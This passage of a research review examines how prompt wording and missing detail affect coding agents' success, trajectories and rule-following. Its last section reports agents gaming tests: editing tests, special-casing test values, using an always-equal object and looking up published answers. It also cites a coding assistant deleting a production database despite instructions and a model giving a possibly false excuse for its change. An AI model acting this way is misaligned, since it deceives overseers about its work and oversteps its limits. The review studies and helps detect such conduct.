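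None of these experiments shows how an agent handles a realistic request about a real repository. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, first examined what developers type, using SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions between developers and coding agents. They took the first request from each of 5,851 sessions and found 1,589 that asked the agent to write new code or fix a bug. They removed 871 of these, mostly text that a model or another tool had written. This left 427 bug fixes and 291 feature requests, 718 in total.

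They compared these with 1,229 issues from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.4 sorted the content of each text into categories based on GitHub's standard issue templates. About 64% of the real requests stated only the problem or the wanted feature, compared with 2.5% of the benchmark issues. Including those that added only miscellaneous details, such as a link or a date, raises the shares to 88% and 7%.

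| Information | Real requests | Benchmark issues |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fix: desired behavior | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bug fix: steps to reproduce the bug | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug fix: environment, such as software versions | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Feature request: motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% |

The style differed as well. About 87% of the real requests were casual and half contained commands, while 94% of the benchmark issues were formal and 89% consisted mainly of statements.

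These figures understate how much information agents get, because they cover only opening messages. A user who starts with a bare request can add details in the next message. A model wrote a third of the 1,589 requests. Most of these were plans from Claude Code, which are probably more detailed than what people type.

### Changing style and content separately

Kim and colleagues then turned benchmark issues into families of prompts for the same task. They divided each issue's text among the categories without rewriting it, so that they could remove one category at a time. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the pieces in the most common style of real requests, which is casual, confident, imperative and not in the first person, leaving code, error messages and file paths unchanged. A second model audited the results, and human annotators checked samples of its judgments. The final set has 381 families, 192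 for bug fixes and 189 for feature requests.

One of the resulting prompts reads, "Fix interactive SpanSelector forcing the axes limits to include 0." A developer who knows the plotting library Matplotlib could work from that. Another is a request to fix an error about duplicate glossary terms "caused by different casing", but it doesn't specify whether spellings that differ only in capitalization should count as the same term.

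For the main comparison, the researchers gave agents one short version of each task that matched the mix of content in the real requests. They tested seven models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash, MiMo V2.5 Pro, MiMo V2.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3. Each ran three times on every task in the mini-SWE-agent harness, with a limit of 100 steps.

All seven models did worse with the short requests, by 4.0 to 8.0 percentage points and 6.4 on average. Scores fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model with the original issues, had the largest drop, so greater ability did not make models in this group less sensitive to the short requests. Most of the models also took slightly more steps and cost about 6% more, which suggests that they searched the repository for the missing information.

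The change also affected the models' ranking. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second and overtook Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about 2.5 times as much per task. A team choosing from the original scores might have paid more for a model that did no better on realistic requests.

The main comparison changes style and content together, so it can't show which caused the fall. Kim and colleagues therefore tested four of the models, changing one thing at a time. They first rewrote the full issue in a casual style, then removed categories one after another. The table shows the results for bug fixes, in percentage points.

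| Step | Average change | Range across four models |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite in a casual style, keeping all content | 0.0 | −1.6 to +0.9 |
| Remove additional information | −1.8 | −3.5 to +0.7 |
| Remove environment details | +0.7 | −2.3 to +3.3 |
| Remove steps to reproduce the bug | −0.8 | −2.1 to +1.2 |
| Remove desired behavior | −8.0 | −8.9 to −7.1 |

Removing the description of the desired behavior accounts for about four-fifths of the total loss, and the effect was statistically significant for all four models. The result also doesn't depend on the order of removal. For the two DeepSeek models, the researchers added this description to five combinations of other information, and success rose by 6.4 to 10.4 points each time. It helped about as much when the steps to reproduce the bug were already there, so those steps did not make up for leaving it out.

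Feature requests have no separate category for desired behavior, because the description of the feature already covers it. The motivation was the most useful extra information. Removing it lowered scores by 3.4 points on average, but most of that drop came from DeepSeek V4 Flash, which lost 7.1 points. The other three models lost between 1.8 and 2.8 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

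### How strong the evidence on style is

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of style for each of the four models on both types of task, and none of the eight comparisons was statistically significant. The tests could still have missed a real difference for an individual model. If one run's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, three runs per version can reliably detect only differences of about 3.4 points or more, and correcting for eight comparisons raises that threshold. For DeepSeek V4 Pro on feature requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 8.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

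The averages across models are more informative. For bug fixes, the average change was 0.0, which is good evidence that a casual style makes little difference on these tasks. For feature requests, the average fell by 1.8 points. The reported run-to-run variation alone would typically move an average like this only about 0.7 points from zero, so a casual style may slightly lower scores on feature requests. The drop could also come from details lost in the rewriting, since the audit allowed minor omissions that did not change the required solution.

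The experiment covers only one target style, and the rewritten requests are still clear English with every file path intact. A confused or rambling request might do more harm. The tasks also come from public benchmarks. If a model has memorized the original fix, style and missing content will affect its results less than they would on unfamiliar code.

### What the missing 8 points consist of

Leaving out the desired behavior clearly hurts performance on these tasks, but the size of the drop depends partly on how Kim and colleagues built them. For tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, they merged the benchmark's added list of requirements with the issue before dividing the text into categories. In a bug report, much of that list describes what the program should do, so it probably ended up under desired behavior. If so, removing that category also removed details that the tests check. In a feature request,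 the same kind of text belongs in the description of the feature, which every version keeps. This may help explain why performance fell more than twice as much on bug fixes as on feature requests.

The 8 points therefore probably combine two kinds of failure. Sometimes the agent could not work out the correct behavior. At other times it may have chosen a sensible behavior that the tests rejected. A user who expected one specific behavior would count both as failures, but a user who would have accepted either the agent's choice or the tested behavior would count only the first. Reviewers would have to read the rejected patches alongside the short requests to tell the two apart.

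Another limitation is that none of the seven models tested was a leading frontier model, and a stronger one might infer the desired behavior from the repository more often. The agents also received a single message and could not ask clarifying questions.

An earlier benchmark, *Saving SWE-Bench* by Garg, Steenhoek and Huang (2026), also rewrote repository tasks to resemble what developers type to agents. According to Kim and colleagues, it changed several properties of each task at once. If scores fall, the cause could be the casual tone, the shorter text, a missing error message or a missing description of the desired behavior. Someone who blamed the tone might train users to write formally, which would not have improved results on the bug fixes in RealSWE. Such a benchmark can still give a realistic estimate of how well an agent will do, but it can't show which property of the prompts to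 change.

### Agents that remain sensitive to paraphrase

Rabanser and colleagues found that robustness to paraphrased instructions on GAIA and τ-bench varied substantially between models, and that the newest models generally showed only modest improvements. But most models scored close to the maximum both when the researchers made tools fail at random with a probability of 20% and when they changed the names and formats of the data that the tools returned.

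They call this pattern counterintuitive, but it has a plausible explanation. A failed tool usually returns an error message, so the agent can detect the failure and try again. An agent that misreads an instruction gets no such signal and may continue to a wrong answer.

The same explanation may account for some of the difference from the coding results. A repository's tests, documentation and code provide a lot of evidence about what a request means. An agent that misreads a bug report may discover its mistake when it runs the program. A GAIA question comes with less such context, so a misreading is harder to notice. In τ-bench, the agent issues refunds and changes bookings, and it can't try out a refund to see whether it is right.

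The harness may also affect the results. Mini-SWE-agent lets a model run any command and revise its work. Rabanser and colleagues used one harness per benchmark and acknowledge that other harnesses could give qualitatively different results.

The rewordings also differed. Those in RealSWE kept technical details exactly, and a model audited every task. Rabanser and colleagues describe much lighter checks, so some of their paraphrases may have lost or changed information. If so, their results partly reflect changes in content as well as wording.

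Part of the disagreement comes from how the two papers present their numbers. On RealSWE's casual rewrites of feature requests, MiMo V2.5 fell from 42.2% to 38.3%. That is a ratio of 0.91 on the robustness measure that Rabanser and colleagues use, and the average for the four models is 0.96. On a chart of robustness scores, 0.91 would look like noticeable sensitivity, yet Kim and colleagues correctly report that the difference is not significant. The two studies may therefore conflict less than their summaries suggest. Settling the question would require testing the same agents on both kinds of task, with equally careful paraphrases and enough repeated runs.

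### Is prompt sensitivity mostly an artifact?

A skeptic could argue that most reported prompt sensitivity comes from how researchers measure it. Hua, Tang and colleagues showed that rigid scoring produced much of the effect in older tests, because it rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. Studies of code have other flaws. ReCode and its successor count a problem as failed if one of five attempts fails, and some of their rewordings are barely English. *Brittlebench* splits the names of variables and runs each prompt once. Other studies remove information and describe the result as a change of phrasing. The best evidence without these flaws is the comparison of styles in RealSWE, where rewriting bug reports changed the average result by 0.0 points. On this view, polishing the wording of a request wastes a developer's time.

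The original complaint about rigid scoring mostly doesn't apply to coding agents. Tests run the program, so the wording of the agent's summary doesn't affect the score. The agent also edits files directly, so nobody has to extract an answer from its text. When a model copies a split word from the prompt into a program, the program is broken and should fail the tests, although a prompt with split variable names may not be a fair test of rewording.

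Hidden tests can require specific behavior that the prompt doesn't mention, so a longer prompt may raise the score by revealing a required detail. That improvement comes from added information rather than wording, but it is still useful to know about because real requests leave out details in the same way.

The skeptic's argument is strongest for average success rates on bug fixes with clear requests. It is weaker for individual tasks, because gains and losses can cancel out in an average, and Kim and colleagues do not compare the number of changed outcomes with the number that change when the same prompt is rerun. Two correct programs can also differ in ways that matter to maintainers. Paleyes and colleagues point out that large differences in structure make code harder to review, even when the programs do the same thing. For a team that mainly wants more bugs fixed, though, the evidence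 favors adding a description of the desired behavior to the prompt before trying new phrasings.

### Finding the cause in a particular agent

A team can use the same method on its own agent. The team needs a set of past requests, perhaps 50, and tests or a reviewer to judge the results. For each request, someone should list separately what is wrong, what should happen instead, how to reproduce the problem, which software versions are involved and why the user wants the change. The person who made the request should provide this information, because a model that fills in the list may guess.

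The team first runs the requests as users wrote them, several times each, to get a baseline. It then adds one missing item at a time and runs every version on the same tasks. The best item to add first is the desired behavior for a bug and the motivation for a new feature. For example, the original request might be, "The monthly report leaves out the last day of the month. Please fix it." To state the desired behavior, the team adds, "A sale at 11 p.m. New York time on January 31 should appear in the January report." If that sentence raises the agent's success rate from four in ten to nine in ten, the original request was probably underspecified.

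It also helps to start from the complete request and remove one item at a time. Two items may contain the same fact, as when the steps to reproduce a bug include the expected output. Adding either one to the bare request would then improve results, but removing either one from the complete request would make no difference.

Missing information takes far fewer attempts to detect than an effect of wording. With 50 requests and typical noise, detecting a difference of 8 points takes about 6 runs of each version of each request, or 300 attempts per version. Detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 15 times as many. At the average costs that Kim and colleagues report, 300 attempts cost about $4 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $100 with Claude Haiku 4.5.

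Once the requests are complete, the team can test the wording by rewording each request in several ways, keeping every fact, name and value on the list, including details such as the time zone. If results differ no more between rewordings than between repeated runs of one version, the team has no evidence that better phrasing will help.

Some tasks may still fail in nearly every run, and the team should read the patches for those tasks. If the tests reject a patch that the complete request allows, they enforce a requirement that the request doesn't state. The team can add the requirement to the request or change the tests to also accept the patch's behavior.

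## How a small difference grows or fades over a multi-step run

Two wordings of a complete request can still lead to different results because of the steps the agent takes during the run. The effect of changing a few words depends on whether later steps magnify the initial difference or correct it.

### From one token to a different patch

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picks each one using probabilities calculated from all the text so far. If two runs differ by one token, the probabilities for every later token also differ slightly. In an agent, the difference soon spreads beyond the model's text. For example, a different phrase in the model's reasoning can lead to a different search command, and the results stay in the text that the model reads at every later step.

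Bjarnason and colleagues traced this process in two runs of the open model Qwen3-32B. In Django, a Python web framework, the `Paginator` class splits long lists into pages. The agent had to add a method for looping over the pages directly. Both runs used the same prompt at temperature 0, and the first 93 tokens of output were identical. At token 94, the model wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other.

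In the first run, the agent then searched a single file, `django/core/paginator.py`, whose location it had assumed. It put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax, and the task failed. In the second run, it searched the whole `django/core/` directory, read more of the code and put the method in the right place.

This case shows how a small difference can affect later steps, but it is weak evidence that the phrase at token 94 decided the result. The agent had the right file in both runs, and the error came later, when it placed its edit. It might have made or avoided that error after either phrase. Testing this would require restarting the agent from token 94 many times with each phrase and comparing the success rates. The failure also depended on the agent not catching the syntax error, which running the edited file would have exposed.

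Runs normally diverge about this early, and a lower temperature only delays the split. In the same small harness, two runs of DeepSWE-preview diverged at a median of token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were token 9 and token 32.

Most of these splits do not change the result. In groups of five runs, Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, solved 49.1% of the tasks in all five and 23.8% in none, so on about 73% of the tasks five different trajectories led to the same result. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer runs to amplify differences, but they did not measure this. A longer run gives a difference more steps to spread, but it also gives the agent more chances to notice a mistake.

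Stray tokens vary at random from run to run, so they make results noisier without favoring either wording, whereas the words of the prompt stay in the text for the whole run and can push the same choice in the same direction every time. Two trajectories will almost always look different, even with the same wording. Rewording the prompt has an effect only if it makes some consequential choice more or less likely.

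### How a shift at one step changes the result

Suppose an agent has to find the file that contains a bug. With one wording, it goes to the right file in 70% of runs. From there it fixes the bug 80% of the time, but if it starts in the wrong file, it succeeds only 30% of the time. Its overall success rate is:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

A second wording lowers the chance of finding the right file to 60% and changes nothing else:

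0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

The 10-point shift at the search lowers the final success rate by 5 points. In general, let p be the chance of the right choice, a the success rate after it, and b the success rate after the wrong one. The overall success rate is pa + (1 − p)b, so changing p by Δp changes the overall rate by Δp × (a − b). Since a − b can't be more than 1, a shift at a single choice never changes the final success rate by more than the size of that shift. The effect is large only when the wording strongly influences the choice and the wrong choice is hard to repair.

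Now suppose that failing tests redirect half of the runs that went to the wrong file. The share of runs that reach the right file rises from 70% to 85% with the first wording and from 60% to 80% with the second. The success rates become 72.5% and 70%, so test feedback improves both results and halves the effect of wording, to 2.5 points. This assumes that a redirected agent does as well as one that started in the right file. In practice it has used up steps and may have left stray edits behind, so the benefit would probably be smaller.

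Small shifts add up when the wording of a prompt affects many choices. Suppose an agent must make ten right choices in a row and cannot recover from a wrong one. If a change in wording lowers the chance of each right choice from 95% to 94%, the overall success rate falls 6 points, from 59.9% to 53.9%. If the agent catches and repairs half of its errors, the success rate falls 3.9 points, from 77.6% to 73.7%.

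A shift that happens only once can fade instead. Suppose one wording lowers the share of runs on the right track by 10 percentage points at the first step and has no further influence. At each later step, the agent gets back on track in 20% of the runs that have gone wrong and goes wrong in 5% of the others. The gap then shrinks by a quarter at each step, to about 2.4 points after five steps. The trajectories may look less and less alike during those steps, even as the gap in the share of runs on track shrinks.

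### What carries a difference forward

A difference in the model's reasoning can influence later steps only if something preserves it. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent loses its earlier reasoning. They ran DeepSeek V4 Flash on 260 tasks in coding, office work, security and web use. After each step, their method deleted about 80% of the reasoning blocks the model had just written, but kept its actions and all tool output.

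The average score hardly changed (0.718 with deletion, 0.699 without), and the agent read 25.5% fewer tokens. But the amount of text deleted did not predict how much computation was saved. Small deletions sometimes changed total computation far more than their size would suggest, and deleting all the reasoning did not always give the shortest run, because the agent then made different decisions. Wang and colleagues call this "trajectory amplification".

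They also compared situations in which the agent's conclusions existed only in its reasoning with situations in which the conclusions had reached code, files or tool output. The agent later had to work something out again, reason further or replan in 67.3% of the first group and 36.2% of the second. In a controlled test, clearing the reasoning after the agent had written the relevant code left the final score unchanged. (The section on standing instructions covers a case in which Claude Code lost earlier reasoning.)

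If this is right, a difference in reasoning will often have no further effect when both runs make the same edit. Once the edits differ, the difference remains in the files even if the reasoning is gone. Someone comparing two trajectories should therefore look at the commands and edits before the model's explanations.

An agent's working habits also vary much less between runs than its wording does. In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) analyzed 143,209 runs using six measures, including the number of actions, the share spent exploring and the number of test runs. They randomly split repeated runs of the same agent into halves and compared the averages. The halves differed on three or more measures in only 0.8% of splits, while 96.7% of pairs of different models with nearly equal success rates in the same harness differed that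 much.

These are averages over many tasks, so a single run can still go badly wrong. But the averages are useful for testing a new wording. If it changes several of them by more than they vary between repeated runs of the old wording, it has probably changed how the agent works, even if the success rate is still too noisy to show an effect.

### Reworded questions and drifting thoughts

*AgentDiff* (Zhang and Guo, 2026) followed the effect of rewording through whole trajectories. The tasks were school arithmetic, competition mathematics and questions that require combining facts from several documents, so the results are only indirect evidence about coding agents.

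Zhang and Guo made up to five new versions of each question, all meant to keep the correct answer the same. Two were "meaning-bearing" rewrites, one a full paraphrase and the other with synonyms for two or three words. The other three changed the presentation by reordering sentences, changing the layout or adding an irrelevant sentence. The researchers ran ten models on these versions and counted how often a model's answer differed from its answer to the original question. They matched the two kinds of change by how much of the text had changed. Across 68 combinations of model, benchmark and prompting method, the meaning-bearing rewrites changed the answer 19.7 percentage points more often than the presentation changes did.

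Zhang and Guo don't report how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated, so their share of changed answers includes changes due to chance. Chance affects both kinds of rewriting, so subtracting one rate from the other should remove most of its effect. The gap between the rates is therefore probably not just noise, but it doesn't measure how much more a paraphrase changes an answer than repeating the prompt does.

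There are better reasons to doubt the size of the gap. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote the paraphrases and synonyms, whereas the presentation changes followed fixed rules. Another small Qwen model checked the rewrites, but some may still have changed the question. Without the Qwen models, the gap shrinks to 11.1 points, so the gap for the Qwen models must have averaged about 40 points. Yet in a final test on a larger Qwen model, the gap averaged only about 1 point in the combinations where Zhang and Guo expected it to be clearest. They also report a positive gap in 64 of the 68 combinations, which is hard to reconcile with a separate breakdown of 28 combinations from the original panel, where only 14 are positive. Paraphrases and synonyms may well do more harm than presentation changes, but 19.7 points is not a reliable estimate of how much.

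The trajectory analysis covers 1,800 runs of that larger Qwen model. Its first action was usually the same after either kind of change. From the second step on, its reasoning moved further from the original after a meaning-bearing rewrite than after a presentation change. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the gap was 0.06 at step 2 and about 0.09 at steps 3 and 4. The model rarely corrected itself. The rates were 2.4% after meaning-bearing rewrites and 2.0% after presentation changes, too close to tell apart.

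Zhang and Guo call this pattern "stealth divergence", because someone who checks only the first action would miss it. But the same model's final answers showed a gap of about 1 point, so most of the extra drift did not change the answer. A tool that flagged every case where two trajectories drifted apart would therefore raise many false alarms.

### When added reasoning steadies an agent

Some prompts are designed to change the steps a model takes before it answers. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out intermediate steps. ReAct prompting has it alternate between writing a thought, taking an action and reading the result, which resembles the basic loop of today's coding agents. Planning-first prompting has it plan the whole task before writing any code.

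Written reasoning can make a model more consistent because later steps can refer back to earlier conclusions. But the model can get any of these conclusions wrong, and every later step may then build on the mistake.

*Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested chain-of-thought prompting on single programming problems, without an agent. It compared asking models for code alone with asking for pseudocode (an informal outline of the program) followed by code. The table shows the share of problems solved in one attempt. MHPP is a set of 210 hard Python problems, and BigCodeBench has longer, more realistic task descriptions.

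| Model | Benchmark | Code only | Pseudocode first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | MHPP | 17.1% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | MHPP | 25.2% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | BigCodeBench | 7.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | MHPP | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | MHPP | 21.9% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | MHPP | 55.2% | 49.0% |

Across all comparisons, the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.705). The GPT-5 models did worse with pseudocode every time. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models already plan internally, so a required outline repeats that work and adds points at which they can commit to a mistake.

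They also damaged the task descriptions in seven ways and measured how far the scores moved. Translating the text into another language and back, which was the closest to an ordinary paraphrase, moved scores by an average of 10.3% of their original value with code only and 6.4% with pseudocode first. Scores moved more with pseudocode first when they replaced letters in words (19.7%, compared with 14.5% for code only) or changed grammatical endings, such as "returns" to "returned" (22.1%, compared with 10.1%).

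One possible explanation is that an outline helps a model recover meaning that is still in the prompt, while a misread word can distort the outline and then the program. But the averages count gains as well as losses, and the undamaged prompts were not rerun as a baseline, so chance contributes to all of these figures by an unknown amount. The pattern also may not hold for newer models.

Liu and colleagues describe three ways in which damaged prompts changed the model's reasoning. Sometimes it grew longer and more repetitive, and sometimes it mixed incompatible interpretations of the task, which did the most harm. In other cases it became shorter and the model committed to a solution earlier, which helped if its first idea was right. The type of change was only weakly related to success, with an association of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's uncertainty early in its answer also predicted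 failure poorly.

One of their examples shows that changing a prompt can alter a model's approach without changing whether its program is correct. The model had to put computer tasks in order by start time and length. Given the original description, it wrote a program that sorts all the tasks by length and ignores start times. Given the same description with irregular capital letters, it wrote one that simulates a clock and looks for tasks that have already started. Neither program is correct as printed, since the second never removes finished tasks from its list and so runs forever.

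Planning before coding can help more when a task has many parts. *MoT* (Pan and Zhang, 2026) tested a method called Modularization-of-Thought, in which the model first plans the main steps, how to carry out each step, and the detailed operations, then writes code to follow the plan. With this method, GPT-4o-mini solved 92.1% of HumanEval's short problems, compared with 88.4% when it got only the problem. On RAL-Bench, where a model must write a whole repository, its average test pass rate rose from 12.2% to 25.8%.

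Three-level plans worked best on HumanEval. Plans with one, two, three and four levels had success rates of 83.5%, 85.4%, 92.1% and 87.2%, and those with one or two levels did worse than no plan at all. Pan and Zhang suggest that shallow plans leave important decisions open, while a fourth level splits the task into too many pieces that the model then has to coordinate.

Their results also suggest that asking for reasoning can make a model that already reasons solve fewer problems. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, DeepSeek-R1 solved 69.4% with a plain prompt and 59.9% with chain-of-thought prompting. It solved 74.9% with Modularization-of-Thought, so the form of the added reasoning also mattered.

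Pan and Zhang give only thin evidence for their claim that Modularization-of-Thought is more robust to changes in the prompt. Synonyms lowered its HumanEval success rate by 1.2% of the original value, or about two problems out of 164, and typos made even less difference. Success with chain-of-thought prompting changed by similarly small amounts. Only shuffling the words within sentences had a large effect, lowering success by 40% with Modularization-of-Thought and by 50% with chain-of-thought, but shuffled words may no longer describe the same task. The comparison also leaves out the plain prompt, so it can't show whether planning makes a model less sensitive to prompt changes.

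These tests mostly measure programs written without feedback. In an agent, extra reasoning can also lead to extra checks. Badertdinov and Golubev compared Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at different reasoning effort settings. From the lowest setting to the highest tested, the average number of actions rose from 31.3 to 54.4, and the share of runs in which the agent reviewed its changes after the last edit rose from 12.7% to 66.8%. Most of the other added actions were searching and reading, with no sign of more wasted steps at the end. The comparison doesn't cover success rate, so it can't show whether the extra checks outweighed the extra opportunities for error.

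The written thought may matter less than the feedback that follows it. In AgentDiff, rewording did not have a significantly different effect with ReAct than with chain-of-thought prompting. An extra thought is most likely to steady a coding agent when it leads to an action that can prove the thought wrong, such as running a test. It is most likely to do harm when the request is already clear, the model already plans well, and the agent acts on its new intermediate conclusions before they are checked.

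### Finding the first divergence that mattered

When comparing two trajectories, it is most useful to find the first difference that lasted and could have affected the result. The very first difference is easy to find, but it is usually a harmless choice of words. In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find the first lasting, potentially important difference in order to collect better runs for training coding models.

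They had five runs of the model GLM-5.1 on each of 300 issues. On 51 issues, some runs succeeded and others failed. For each of these issues, they paired the successful and failed runs that were most alike in actions taken, files explored and files changed. This made it more likely that the two runs had reached a comparable point before diverging.

A language model then read both trajectories and looked for the earliest lasting difference relevant to the outcome. It had to ignore updates to the agent's to-do list, harmless changes of order, different ways of reading the same content, and differences in wording. A difference counted only if it changed one of the following:

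- the agent's hypothesis about the problem
- the part of the repository it was considering
- what an edit did to the code
- how it checked its work
- how it recovered from a failure
- when it decided to stop

The model could also answer that the runs had no meaningful divergence or had never reached comparable points.

Almost anything in a failed run can look like a mistake in hindsight, so Li and colleagues added a second check. They gave the model only what the agent had seen up to the divergence, plus the next action in each run, without indicating which run had succeeded. The model judged whether the situations were comparable and whether each action was reasonable, then repeated the judgment with the order of the runs reversed.

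Li and colleagues excluded pairs in which the failed run had ended in a timeout or a technical error, which left 43 pairs. The model found a meaningful divergence in 40 of them. The runs differed in how the agent implemented the fix in 25 pairs, in how it checked its work in 12, and in its hypothesis in 3. None of the divergences was about finding the right place in the code. This fits the Django case, where the agent had the right file but misplaced its edit. However, choosing pairs that explored and changed similar files also made differences in location less likely to appear.

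A second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, repeated the analysis. For 40 of the 43 pairs, the two models agreed on whether there was a meaningful divergence. When both found one, they chose exactly the same point in 20 of 43 cases, a count that includes a few of the pairs set aside earlier. They agreed much less on whether both next actions were reasonable, giving the same verdict on 60.5% of the pairs, only slightly more than expected by chance. A divergence point chosen by a model is therefore a good place to start reading, but a person should check it.

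All of these pairs came from repeated runs with the same prompt, so a divergence between one run of each wording does not show that the wording caused it. The next step is to count how often the agent makes each choice under each wording, using only new runs. For the monthly report, the good and bad runs might diverge over whether the agent runs the tests after its edit. If it skips the tests equally often with both wordings, this choice does not explain the effect of wording, even if it explains why one run failed.

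To measure how much the choice matters, the tester can restore the files and the conversation to the moment before it, then have the agent continue many times with each choice. Li and colleagues use a shorter version of this method, running two possible next actions for a few steps from the same saved state. Full continuations give the success rates a and b from the worked example, and the count gives Δp. Multiplying Δp by a − b estimates how much of the effect of wording comes from this choice. If a rewording lowers success by 5 points and the product is only 1 point, most of the effect comes from elsewhere.

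Measuring the choice itself also takes fewer runs than measuring the final result. In the worked example, with the same error rates as in the earlier sample-size calculation, a tester would need about 350 independent runs per wording to detect the fall from 70% to 60% in how often the agent finds the right file. Detecting the resulting fall in success from 65% to 60% would take about 1,470 runs per wording.

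## How wording changes whether an agent keeps to the rules

An agent can make the monthly report's failing test pass by correcting the date comparison or by editing the test. If the score depends only on whether the tests pass, both runs count as successes. Rewording the prompt can therefore change how an agent behaves without changing its success rate.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) found that agents cheated less when a short paragraph forbade it. The researchers ran 22 models on 23 security puzzles, in which an agent has to find a hidden string by exploiting a weakness in a program or cipher. The agents could run commands, edit files and search the web, which let them cheat by looking up published solutions or searching the test setup for the answer. Twenty-one of the models had valid runs both with and without the rule. Those models passed 205 tasks without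 the rule and 204 with it, but passes that involved cheating fell from 75 to 30.

A stricter version of the rule listed the forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. Across all 22 models, the pass rate fell from 41.5% with no rule to 36.6% with this version, while the share of tasks solved without cheating rose from 26.1% to 34.4%. Someone choosing a prompt by its pass rate would have picked the one that produced the most cheating, and a prompt optimizer that uses only the score can make the same mistake.

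### What to record besides success

Most violations leave traces in the files or the command log. The checks below draw partly on *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks.

| Conduct | How to find it |
|---|---|
| Altered tests | Compare the test files with the originals, then restore the originals and rerun them |
| Code fitted to a particular test | Look for unusual values that appear in both the patch and the tests, and try inputs that the tests don't use |
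| Tampering with the test system | Look for code that detects when it is being tested, or that changes how values are compared |
| Forbidden actions | Read a log of commands and network requests that the agent can't edit |
| Insecure code | Run the same security checks on the patches from every wording |
| False reports of completion | Compare the agent's final message with its patch and the test results |

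*TestJack* counts remarks in the transcript such as "let me just make the test pass" only as supporting evidence. That is sensible, because an agent might write the same sentence before an honest fix.

Violations also differ in how much harm they do. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They measure the frequency and severity of violations separately, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. They leave this score out of their overall reliability average because averaging could hide rare disasters.

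The safety score can also hide rare but severe violations. An agent that breaks a rule in 4% of runs, with a low severity of 0.25, scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. An agent that does something disastrous in 1% of runs, with a severity of 1, also scores 0.99. Reporting violation rate and severity separately, and listing every severe violation, is safer.

### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

An agent that never cheats on ordinary tasks may have had no reason to. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives agents a reason to cheat by using a model to alter the tests of existing coding tasks so that the tests contradict the specification. In one version, a single test expects a wrong value, such as 3 where the right answer is 2. In the other, two tests require different results for the same input. A solution that follows the specification always fails, so the pass rate on these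 tasks measures how often the agent cheats.

The agents could read and edit the tests, and some edited them although their instructions forbade it. Others left the tests unedited, but wrote code that recognized a test and returned the value needed to pass it. In one run, GPT-5 wrapped an error code in an object that counts as equal to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed.

Zhong and colleagues compared four wordings on 103 competition programming problems that had been altered to make them unsolvable. All four wordings prohibited changes to the tests. The two loosest asked the model to implement the specification, and one of these also asked it to pass all the tests. With either one, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the tasks. The strictest also told the model to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification, and not to shape the code to pass that test. With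 this wording, GPT-5 cheated on 1% of the tasks and o3 on 33%. On the original, solvable problems, wording made no statistically significant difference to the models' scores.

The effect was much smaller on 349 tasks from real repositories. With the strict wording, GPT-5 cheated on 54% and Claude Opus 4.1 on 50%. A looser wording raised these rates to 66% and 55%, though Claude's increase is small enough to be chance. Some of this apparent cheating may have been confusion. In one task, the agent had to stop using an outdated setting, but the altered test required the old behavior. Claude Opus 4.1 followed the test and described the result as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

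Letting agents end a run by reporting that the task needed a person reduced cheating in some models more than the strict wording alone did. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the repository tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

### What current models do

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a similar experiment on seven newer models. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. They told the models to implement the specification and leave the test file alone, and said the task would be accepted when all tests passed. In half of the runs, they also warned that a human auditor would review every file change. In later runs, they left out the auditor and added guidance for handling a contradiction. The table shows how often each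 model cheated.

| Model | Original instructions | With the auditor warning | With guidance on contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% | 0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Ozer and Nti describe the guidance as one sentence, but it gave the specification priority over the test, told the agent to leave the test failing and explain the conflict, and added that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome. The original prompt specified none of this, so the drop to zero came from added information rather than rewording. The strictest wording in *ImpossibleBench* also added information.

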